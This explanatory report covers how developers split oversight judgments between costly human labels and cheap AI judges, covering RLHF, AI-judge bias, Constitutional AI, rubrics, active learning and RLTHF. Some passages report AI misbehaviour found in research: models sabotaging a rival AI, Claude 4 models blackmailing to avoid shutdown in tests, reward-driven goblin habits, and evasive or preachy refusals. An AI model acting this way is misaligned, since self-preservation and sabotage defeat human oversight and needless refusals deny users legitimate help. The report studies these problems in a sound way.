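# Dividing oversight between costly human judgments and cheap AI judgments

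## What human and AI judgments cost, and what they are used for

Training and supervising an AI system takes a very large number of judgments, such as which of two answers is better, whether a report meets its brief, or whether a program may delete a folder. People used to make nearly all of these judgments, but AI judges now make many of them. An AI judge is a model that scores, compares or approves the outputs or actions of an AI system. Human judgments are slow and expensive, while AI judgments are fast and often nearly free, so developers have to decide where to use the scarce human ones. Judgments are counted in labels. A label is one recorded judgment on one item, called a human label if a person made it and an AI label if an AI judge did.

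### Training, measuring and approving

In the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, labels affect the model only indirectly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the process. The developer starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. For a given prompt, the developer collects two responses, and a person labels which is better. This is called a preference label. In one example from PRISM, a public dataset, the question was who the South African president is. One model named Jacob Zuma. The person preferred the other model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. Developers collect comparisons because most people find it far easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

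A preference label records only which response won, while training needs a number for every response the model might give. So the developer fits a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score r. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers A. A one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a single score means little by itself.

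The last step is to train the policy, the model that the developer wants to improve. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting point. The divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved, and a larger τ penalises that movement more heavily. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

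AI labels can replace human labels at the comparison step. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a text with two candidate summaries and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". Because the order of the summaries affected the model's answer, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. The reward model learns from the resulting graded label, such as 0.6 for one summary and 0.4 for the other, much as it would from a person's choice.

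Measuring a model takes fewer labels, but they can be much harder to produce. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, and each model was compared nine times on each of 220 tasks, so one model's result took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. That result is the share of the model's work that experts judged as good as the human's or better, which was 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an AI judge to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

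In deployment, a judgment decides whether an output is used. Patwardhan and colleagues work out the savings from one arrangement, in which a professional asks a model for a draft, reviews it, asks again if it falls short, and does the job unaided if no draft will do. The reviewer can also be a model. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, set up a loop in which one model carries out a small research project, a second grades it against 26 criteria, and the first revises it. With an agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, the reviewer may be approving a single command. A wrong approval lets a particular action through, whereas a wrong preference label is one among thousands, and the others may outweigh it.

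### The price of a label

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) offers an unusually clean price comparison because people and a model answered the same two questions to identify hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Crowd workers from Prolific, a recruitment platform for online studies, were paid £9 an hour and labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or 8.3 cents each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Human labels cost nearly eighty times as much per comment.

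Crowd labels can cost much more than this. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether readers can tell a singular "they" from a plural one. Each crowd label nominally cost 41 cents, but the cost rose to 93 cents when it included the pay of workers whose answers were unusable.

Expert judgments cost far more. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily tally of job advertisements, put the median for mathematics and science work open to US residents at $90 an hour on 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the median ranged from $24 on the worst-paying platform to $300 on the best. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for civil rights attorneys. These are advertised rates, and the cost of a judgment also depends on how long it takes. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed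 51 practising lawyers, who took a median of 1.92 minutes to choose between two pieces of legal work and 4.73 minutes to score one piece against a list of criteria. The study valued the time of lawyers from a data company at $125 an hour and that of law-firm lawyers at $1,000, though much of the time was unpaid. At those rates, one comparison comes to $4 or $32. A *GDPval* comparison takes over an hour, so it would cost more than $90 at the median rate for mathematics and science. The price of a human label therefore varies by a factor of about a thousand.

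AI labels also vary in price, and the most expensive can cost more than human labels. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates costs for a task of marking opinions in text, with a generous allowance of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) per example. A model on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent per example, while GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, would cost about 36 cents. Crowd workers cost 41 pence per example for three separate labels, or roughly 18 cents per label, about half the estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro.

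In 2023 Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI preference label cost 6 cents and a human one 67 cents, leaving out the cost of training the annotators and setting up the model. The price of a given level of AI ability falls very fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on a set of benchmarks and found that it fell 13-fold each year. A 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, within 18 months, only 0.04 cents. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

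Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found, however, that the price per completed task has stopped falling. Reasoning models write out long intermediate work before they answer, and their token use has grown faster than token prices have fallen. This is compatible with Roodman and Bye's result, because they hold ability fixed and look for the cheapest model that has it, while Zhu counts what buyers pay to get a task done. A developer content with last year's standard of judging will pay much less than before, but one who moves the judging to each new reasoning model may pay as much per verdict as before.

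### Delay

Human labels can arrive too late even when they are affordable. The people in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* needed one to two hours per 100 examples and could work about eight hours a day. Buying preference labels in bulk takes longer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the survey of the same title by Liu and colleagues) describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, that delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers must book mathematics or coding labellers weeks in advance.

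In the meantime, the model changes. Preference labels are most useful when they compare responses from the current model or a closely related one, but labels that arrive after further training describe responses the model no longer gives. The reward model also becomes outdated, or "stale" as Lee and colleagues call it, once the policy's responses have moved away from those in its training data. One remedy is to periodically collect new labels and train a new reward model, but this is slow. Lee and colleagues also tried having an AI judge score each new response from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model, which no human workforce could do fast enough.

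More money speeds up bulk labeling, since a hundred workers finish sooner than ten, but it does much less for an agent that has to wait for a yes or no. In Alexander's experiment, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash issued an average of 58 commands in a first session of about seven minutes, or about one every seven seconds. If a person took a minute to approve each command, the session would last more than an hour, regardless of the person's pay.

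### Why cheap labels bring a different kind of error

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers are acceptable, and estimates it from n labels. The estimate can miss for two reasons. A different random sample of answers would have given a somewhat different figure. This is noise, and it shrinks as n grows. The judge may also be too lenient or too strict on average. In an AI judge this is judge bias, a systematic error that stays however many labels the developer collects. To see how the two combine, split the error into the estimate's distance from its own average and the distance of that average from the truth. After squaring and averaging, the cross term drops out, because the estimate falls above its own average as much as below it. That leaves:

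mean squared error = bias² + variance/n

A yes-or-no label has variance p(1 − p), where p is the rate of yes labels, so the variance is about 0.25 when p is near 50%.

At invented prices of $1 per human label and one cent per AI label, $1,000 buys 1,000 human labels or 100,000 AI labels. The standard error, the typical size of the noise, is the square root of 0.25/1,000, or 1.6 percentage points, for the human labels. For the AI labels it is the square root of 0.25/100,000, or 0.16 points. But if the human labels are right on average and the AI judge passes 4 points too many answers, the AI estimate will be about 4 points off, and buying a million more AI labels won't reduce that error. As few as 156 human labels would do equally well, since their standard error, the square root of 0.25/156, is also 4 points.

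The AI labels win when their total error is smaller. With b for the judge bias, the condition is

b² + 0.25/100,000 < 0.25/1,000

which gives b < 0.0157, a bias below about 1.57 points. More generally, with a budget B, a human price h and an AI price a, the condition is b² < p(1 − p)(h − a)/B. The budget is in the denominator, so a bigger budget calls for a better judge: the AI labels can afford a bias of 5 points at $100 but only half a point at $10,000. The price of AI labels, by contrast, has almost stopped mattering. If they became free, the threshold would rise from 1.57 points to 1.58. At this stage falling prices help only if the developer spends the savings on a less biased judge.

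The biases of real AI judges fall on both sides of such a threshold. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses an AI judge for objective checks, such as whether a computed value is correct. The judge agreed with human experts on 96.2% of verdicts. If every disagreement had gone the same way, the bias would have been almost 4 points, but most of them cancelled out, and the two pass rates, 69.1% and 69.9%, differed by only 0.8 points. At the invented prices, AI labels are better value than human labels for estimating that rate.

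Looser tasks give much worse figures. Alexander had the same AI judges mark the same projects repeatedly, and the marks differed by almost 4 points on average. Averaging repeated marks would remove that noise, but not the gap of about 9 points between the mark a model gave its own project and the marks other models gave it. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people judged about 20% of the facts about a user relevant to a request, while AI judges chose 40 to 60%. If the human rate is right, a random sample of four human labels would estimate it as well as any number of labels from a judge that is 20 points too high.

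A chapter summary from Manning, a publisher of programming books, describes human preference data as "high-noise/low-bias". The worked example relies on this assumption, which will not hold everywhere because people share habits of judgment too. A developer cannot detect bias in AI labels from those labels alone, however many there are. Someone has to supply reference labels, which are treated as correct when a developer measures a judge's accuracy. Despite the savings they found, Hakimi and colleagues kept 1,200 comments with human labels for this purpose. A developer can also combine human and AI labels by using a small human sample to estimate the AI judge's bias and subtract it. Bias matters more in training than in measurement, because a policy can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

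### Five ways to spend the human judgments

In the cheapest proposal, people write the rules and AI judges apply them to every item. In active learning, people label only the items whose labels should improve the model most. Under escalation, an AI judge decides the items it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive judge, with a person as the last judge in the chain. In random audits, people label a random sample of items so that their labels can correct the AI judge's average error. Some researchers would instead have people make the decisions with AI help, so that each hour of human work produces better judgments.

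Much of the disagreement is about whether a pipeline can detect which AI judgments are wrong. Escalation depends on this, because a case is never sent to a person if the AI judge is confident but mistaken. Random audits don't depend on it, but they use many human labels on items the AI judge got right. Another dispute is over what happens to a model trained on cheap labels, and the case for leaving the labelling to AI judges depends on the answer. The remaining question is how good the human judgments are. If a tired crowd worker or a hurried expert is wrong as often as the AI judge, escalating a hard case to that person gains nothing, and an audit corrects the AI labels to match faulty human ones.

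## The case for letting AI judges do most of the labelling

A person who writes a rule for an AI judge influences every comparison the judge makes under it, whereas a person labelling by hand settles only one comparison at a time. Writing the rule takes the same effort whether the judge applies it a thousand times or a million. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wrote 16 principles, and an AI judge used them to produce 182,831 preference labels, or about 11,400 per principle.

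AI judges have advantages besides price. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels, even when a developer publishes them. An AI judge can instead follow a page of principles that anyone can read and object to. The principles are also quick to change. If a developer decided that its standard was wrong and wanted all 182,831 labels redone, that would cost about $11,000 with an AI judge and $122,000 with people, at the prices Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023, and people would need weeks to do it. An AI judge can also label the current policy's responses as they appear, so its labels needn't become outdated. It applies the same text to every item, without fatigue affecting its labels.

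Bai and colleagues also argue that as models overtake people at some tasks, human labellers will not improve to match, but a judge built from the newest model might. Their argument depends on the judge staying aligned with its developers' intentions as it becomes more capable.

### How the judge's answer becomes a reward

The labelling prompt that Lee and colleagues used has up to four parts: instructions, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate responses, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=", which the judge completes with its verdict. The developer can also ask the judge to explain which response is better, add that explanation to the prompt, and then ask for the verdict.

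The label comes from the probabilities that the judge gives to "1" and "2" as its next token, rescaled to add up to one. The order of the responses can influence the label more than their content does. Lee and colleagues tested three judges from Google's PaLM 2 family by swapping the order of the two summaries. The largest judge chose the same position again, and therefore the other summary, in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%.

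Averaging the two orders corrects for this, and a little algebra shows how far. Let q be the judge's preference for response A on its content, and b the pull of first place. If the two simply add, the probability the judge gives A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(q + b))) when A comes first, and 1 / (1 + exp(−(q − b))) when A comes second.

With q = 0.5 and b = 1, the judge picks A 82% of the time when A comes first and 38% when it comes second, an average of 60%. The average is above 50% whenever q is positive, however large b is, because first place helps A in one run and hurts it equally in the other. But a strong bias pulls the average towards 50%. At b = 3 it is only 52%, so the label barely reflects the judge's real preference.

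The reward model then learns from the averaged figure. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it matches a 60% label when it scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. A 95% label requires a lead of about 2.9 points, so an overconfident judge can distort the rewards considerably. Bai and colleagues had this problem when their judge reasoned step by step. It usually ended with a probability near 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. They therefore limited these labels to between 40% and 60%, so that no pair could require a lead of more than about 0.4 points.

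An AI judge can score responses directly from 1 to 10, without a reward model. The developer averages the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so a judge that puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8 gives 7.5. With the same small judge on the summarization task, people preferred the policy trained on direct scores to the one trained through a reward model 60% of the time. But the judge has to run on every response throughout training, so Lee and colleagues used their smallest model. For the same money, a developer could use a much larger judge to label a dataset once.

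### Constitutional AI in 2022

Bai and colleagues wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests without using any human labels about harm. They started from a model trained only to be helpful, which would comply with almost anything. In the first stage, they gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model answered, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time under a principle drawn at random. In one example, it recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, criticised this as an invasion of privacy, and then advised against breaking in. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful, and the researchers trained a new model on them.

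In the second stage, this new model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge chose between them using another randomly drawn principle. A reward model was then trained on these labels and 135,296 human labels on helpfulness, so people still did half of the labelling.

Crowd workers who chatted with the finished models found the policy trained with AI harm labels less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also almost never evasive, whereas the older policy often gave stock refusals. These results favour AI labels, but the comparison was uneven because the older policy was judged by a standard its labellers had never been given. Those labellers had simply been asked to choose the more harmless response, and a refusal is as harmless as a response can be. For the final test, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer responses that engaged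 with the question and explained the objection.

The result is better evidence for the flexibility of written rules. Once Bai and colleagues had decided that evasiveness was a fault, they could write principles against it, while the old human labels still favoured it. They later revised the principles on a smaller scale, after a policy trained for too long became preachy and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. This seemed to help, though they judged the improvement by reading samples and did not measure it.

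### A direct comparison with human labels

Lee and colleagues at Google made the missing comparison between training on human labels and training on AI labels. They took existing sets of human preference labels, had an AI judge label the same pairs, and trained one policy on each kind of label. People then compared both policies with the supervised baseline, the model before any preference training. The work appeared in 2023 and at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

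| Human verdict on the policy | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to baseline | 73% | 71% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to baseline | 64% | 63% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Responses rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences on summaries and helpful dialogue are not statistically significant. When people compared the two policies directly, they preferred the AI-labelled one 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Both policies had learned to write longer summaries, which readers tend to favour, and correcting for length removes about half of the apparent gain over the baseline on summaries, equally for both kinds of label. The difference on harmlessness is statistically significant, and there the AI labels did better. However, people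 rated each response only as harmful or harmless, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 100%.

Lee and colleagues' estimate of 6 cents for an AI label includes running the judge twice, once with the responses in each order, at OpenAI's 2023 prices for GPT-4. The 67 cents for a human label is Google's list price for reading about 300 words.

A reward model that agrees with people less often can still produce a better policy. On human labels held back for testing, reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels on all three tasks: 74% against 79% on summaries, 68% against 76% on helpfulness, and 70% against 72% on harmlessness. Yet the policies trained with them were as good or better. Lee and colleagues think a gap in accuracy is natural, because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. They also trained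 two policies on AI labels from different prompts, one of which was more detailed and asked the judge to reason first. People preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time. The judge agreed with people slightly more often under that prompt (78.0% against 76.1%), but the reward model trained on its labels agreed with them less often (74.2% against 77.9%). A developer who picks a reward model only by its agreement with human labels, which is the usual check, may therefore pick the wrong one.

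The experiment also suggests that more detailed instructions helped little. Replacing a one-line request with detailed criteria raised the judge's agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries, lowered it slightly on helpfulness, and raised it by less than a point on harmlessness. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed summary prompt lowered agreement to 69.8%. Agreement varied much more with the choice of model, from 62.7% for the smallest judge to 78.0% for the largest. Bai and colleagues similarly found in their first stage that using more principles didn't make the rewritten answers less harmful.

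Under one of the 16 principles, the judge picks the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge has to fill in nearly all of that standard from its own training, which weakens the claim that one human sentence governs thousands of verdicts. The sentence is an effective use of human effort only if the judge already has roughly the right idea of wisdom, because the judge can't get that idea from the sentence.

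### Constitutions and rubrics in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with an 84-page document, much of which explains the reasons for its guidance. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the change, Claude uses the document to write training conversations, write responses that fit its values, and rank possible responses. Ranking is the same labelling job as in 2022, but the model now also produces the examples it judges.

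In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain why a list of rules was no longer enough. They accept that clear rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, and they keep a few absolute prohibitions for cases where an error would be very serious. Elsewhere they prefer to explain their aims and let the model judge. They worry that a narrow rule can teach a model something broader than intended. For example, a model trained to "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", even when this does the person no good, might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about helping. If they are right, training could go wrong even when every label under the rule is correct.

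*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic that support this. In test scenarios that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI's work, the model acted unethically 22% of the time. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios and used an AI judge to keep only transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with Anthropic's reward model worked even less well. When the researchers prompted the model to discuss its ethical reasons while it wrote the transcripts, then removed the prompt before training, the rate fell to about 3%.

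The judge worked as intended in the first attempt, passing only transcripts that showed good behaviour, but a verdict of "pass" contains little to learn from. The most efficient dataset instead used the constitution to improve the answers themselves. It consisted of conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, and in the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% without this rewriting and about 1% with it. A laboratory that has put its human effort into a written text may gain more from using the text to improve the training answers than from using it to grade them.

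Rubrics are another way to reuse human judgment, broader than a single label but narrower than a constitution. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one task. The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Suppose a doctor writes three criteria for a question about chest pain: the response advises urgent care (weight 5), gives correct facts about aspirin (3) and uses plain language (2). A response that meets the first and last earns 7/10. The same rubric can be used to score every response the policy writes to that question, but not responses to other questions. Long rubrics also suit AI judges better than people. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took more than twice as long to score a piece of work against criteria as to choose between two pieces, while an AI judge needs only a few more tokens.

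Criteria narrow the judge's task. A model with no medical judgment of its own may correctly identify whether a response advises urgent care, because it only has to read the response. The difficult work falls to the person who writes the criteria, since a policy gets no reward for a good quality that they omit. If the developer saves money by having a model write the rubrics too, humans again contribute only general instructions.

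Lee and colleagues trained a reward model without human preference labels, but Anthropic still buys such labels. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that crowd workers help improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

### Average quality and rare cases

The case for AI labels relies heavily on results like Lee and colleagues', which are easy to overgeneralize. Their tasks were Reddit post summaries and general conversation, which any careful reader can judge. Average quality on those tasks can be equal even if quality differs greatly on a few important prompts.

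Suppose one prompt in a hundred raises a serious medical or legal matter. On these prompts people prefer the AI-labelled policy's response only 10% of the time, and on all others the two policies are equal. The overall win rate is then

0.99 × 50% + 0.01 × 10% = 49.6%.

A developer would need 62,500 comparisons to tell 49.6% from 50% with a margin of two standard errors, since the standard error would have to be 0.2 points and 0.25/0.002² is 62,500. Lee and colleagues' human evaluation had about 2,000 items in total, with three raters for each. But 25 comparisons drawn only from the serious prompts would reveal the problem, because their standard error is about 10 points and the shortfall is 40. A final check therefore needs far fewer human judgments if someone has first worked out which rare cases matter.

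AI judges may be weaker on such cases. On the professional tasks in *GDPval*, the AI judge agreed with experts less often than the experts agreed with one another. Lee and colleagues' largest judge seemed to do better on summaries, agreeing with people 78% of the time, compared with 73 to 77% agreement between people. But they tested it only on pairs where the human labeller was highly confident, which were probably easier. They recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

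Safety training provides an example of a gap that average quality concealed. Kutasov and colleagues report that when Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour consisted of chat without software tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but not for agents, and in tests some of the models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The reward model used at the time did not help, because it was poorly calibrated about good behaviour in such settings. People had set the company's principles, but the training prompts rarely put a model in a situation where it would need them.

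### What people still supply, and how a bad rule spreads

People thus still choose the prompts, and this was a large human input even in 2022. Bai and colleagues used 42,496 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and had a model generate another 140,335 in the same manner. People also wrote the principles and the worked examples for the judge. Finally, crowd workers made more than 18,000 comparisons to find out which of 24 model versions were better. That last step is difficult to hand to an AI judge, because if the same judge both trains the policy and evaluates it, any fault they share will look like success.

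An error in a rule affects more labels than an error in any of the other inputs. Individual labellers make different mistakes, many of which cancel out, but a faulty rule pushes every label made under it in the same direction. If one of the 16 principles had been badly wrong, the random draw would have applied it to about one label in 16, or some 11,400 labels. A developer using only that principle would have had no correct labels to offset the error. Bai and colleagues found that the reward model behaved more robustly when they drew from all 16 principles than when they used one throughout. Drawing from all 16 dilutes a mistake in a single principle but does not correct a mistaken assumption that all of them share.

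Flawed instructions can also spoil human labels. The evasive assistant came from an instruction that human labellers followed in producing thousands of labels. But a crowd worker who finds an instruction absurd can complain or quietly ignore it, whereas an AI judge will usually keep applying it until a person looks at the results.

By then the error may have spread beyond the place where the developer introduced it. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality with a reward that was meant to favour good answers in that style but accidentally favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. A mistaken written rule would also enter training through the reward, though the fault in this case was not necessarily in a written rule. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, and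 that training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that training of GPT-5.5 had begun before anyone found the cause, and that this model mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

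## The case for spending human labels where the model learns most

Rewriting a rule changes how an AI judge labels every item, but it doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. Human labels can, though most of them only confirm a verdict that was already right. In one experiment described below, a pipeline using AI labels alone reached about 75% accuracy on pairs of chatbot responses, so if people had labelled every pair, about three in four of their labels would have changed nothing.

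Supporters of active learning are willing to let AI judges do most of the labelling, but want each human label used where they expect it to improve the model most.

### How much one label can teach

Suppose a person prefers response A to response B, and the reward model had given A a probability p of winning. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, training on that label widens A's lead by an amount proportional to 1 − p. That factor is 0.05 when p is 95%, 0.5 when p is 50%, and 0.9 when p is 10%, where the reward model wrongly favored B.

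Nobody knows the label in advance, so the simplest method, uncertainty sampling, is to ask people to label the pairs for which p is closest to 50%. If the reward model's probabilities are accurate, the average size of a label's push on the model is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.095 when p is 95%.

But a label that changes the model a lot isn't always useful. A reward model may give a pair 50% because it has seen too few similar examples, or because people disagree about that pair. In the second case, half the labels raise the score and half lower it, so on average the model learns nothing from them.

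An ensemble, a set of reward models that start from different random weights, can help to tell these cases apart. If every member gives a 50% chance that a person will prefer response A in one pair, a label would not favour one member over another. Suppose that for a second pair, half of the members give A 90% and the other half give it 10%. The average is still 50%, but one half must be badly wrong. If a person chooses A, the first half becomes nine times as credible as the second, and the weighted estimate for A rises to 82%. The expected information from a label is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the members' predictions. That is zero bits for the first pair and 0.53 bits for the second, out of a maximum of one.

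Results from choosing labels this way have been mixed. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people about the pairs on which an ensemble disagreed most, and on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Later theory was more encouraging. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) proves that choosing prompts uniformly at random can waste labels, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a selection method with a guarantee on how many labels it needs. In *Exploration at Scale using Epistemic Neural Networks*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran experiments in which estimates of the reward model's uncertainty let them reach high performance with far fewer queries.

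### Ten times fewer labels, with a simulated labeller

The same DeepMind group has since reported a much larger gain. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, which can be paired in 120 ways. An ensemble of 100 small networks, all built on one large model, estimated the chance that one response would beat the other in each pair. The algorithm requested a label for the pair on which the networks' estimates varied most. After every 64 labels, it updated the reward model and the policy.

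One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral.", and the pair with the least was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A choice between the last two would give almost no information about what people want.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method performed as well as standard training with 200,000. Choosing which pairs to label accounts for only part of the gain. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that chose pairs at random but still updated both models after each batch, and it too did much better than the standard method. In the standard method, every response came from the starting policy, so no labels covered responses from later versions of the policy.

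The labels in this experiment came from a simulator rather than from people. The simulator was a reward model based on Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both responses, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew a winner at random with that probability. The simulated choices therefore followed exactly the formula that the new reward model assumed. Real people are less consistent and may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The final win rates also came from the simulator, so a policy that learned to exploit its quirks would have appeared to improve.

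The paper's 1,000-fold gain in label efficiency is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's results and extended both, predicting that a million labels under the new method would match a billion under the old one. Their training set had 200,000 prompts with one label each, so they had to extend the old method's curve 5,000-fold.

### RLTHF: finding the AI labels most likely to be wrong

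The DeepMind method collects new labels from scratch. A developer who already has a cheap AI label for every pair needs to know which ones to have people check. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose an algorithm for this, whose name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. It works as follows:

1. An AI judge, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, labels every pair in a random quarter of the dataset.
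2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels.
3. The reward model scores both responses in each pair. The reward gap is the score of the response the judge chose minus the score of the one it rejected. The algorithm sorts the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest, which gives a falling curve.
4. The algorithm finds two bends in the curve. Before the first, the "elbow", the gaps are large and the AI labels are mostly right. After the second, the "knee", the gaps drop steeply and the labels are often wrong.
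5. It mirrors the gap at the elbow around zero. If the elbow is at +2, the mirrored point is at −2. The reward model contradicts the labels below that point so strongly that the algorithm flips them without asking anyone.
6. People label the next pairs, starting from the mirrored point, until they have done 4% of the quarter.
7. The developer builds a new training set. It contains the human labels, each repeated four times, and the AI labels from the more reliable part of the curve. A safety margin before the knee is left out. The developer trains a new reward model on this set, and the process repeats from step 3.

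A reward model can contradict the labels it was trained on because it mainly learns patterns that many labels share. A label that goes against those patterns has little influence, so its pair ends up with a small or negative gap.

Each round uses human labels on 4% of a quarter of the dataset, or 1% of the whole, so six rounds use them on 6%. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of 161,000 pairs of chatbot responses, that is about 9,700 labels. Accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6%. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, human labels on 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then used the last reward model to relabel the full dataset and trained a policy on the result. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the policy's responses with those of a model without preference training.

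| Labels used to train the policy | Win rate, chatbot responses | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI labels, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with the same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On these figures, RLTHF slightly outperforms full human labelling with about a fifteenth of the human effort. But the experiment used human labels collected years earlier. Whenever the algorithm selected an example for human labelling, Xu and colleagues looked up its label in the existing dataset.

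They had also altered the human labels. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then flipped every label that contradicted it, which changed 25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the summary labels. They treated the resulting labels as correct throughout. They did this because both datasets contain many human mistakes, which the algorithm would seek out because they look like hard cases. Training on the flipped labels did produce a better policy, with a win rate on chatbot responses of 55.7%, against 51.0% with the original labels. But flipping the labels removed a difficulty that a real project would face. People would be labelling the most confusing few per cent of the data, where they are likely to make more mistakes than usual, without a reward model trained on 161,000 human labels to correct them. The experiment therefore shows that RLTHF can recover a clean set of labels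 from a small part of it, but is weaker evidence of how well RLTHF would work with 9,700 fresh labels from tired workers.

The human labels barely improved accuracy when Xu and colleagues tested the method without repeating those labels or leaving out the doubtful AI ones. After five rounds, accuracy on chatbot responses was 75.8%, compared with 75.7% with no human labels and 87.7% with the full method. The uncorrected AI labels outnumbered the human ones. A developer who pays for well-chosen human labels but only mixes them into a large AI-labelled dataset may therefore gain almost nothing.

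### Expert labels at the boundary

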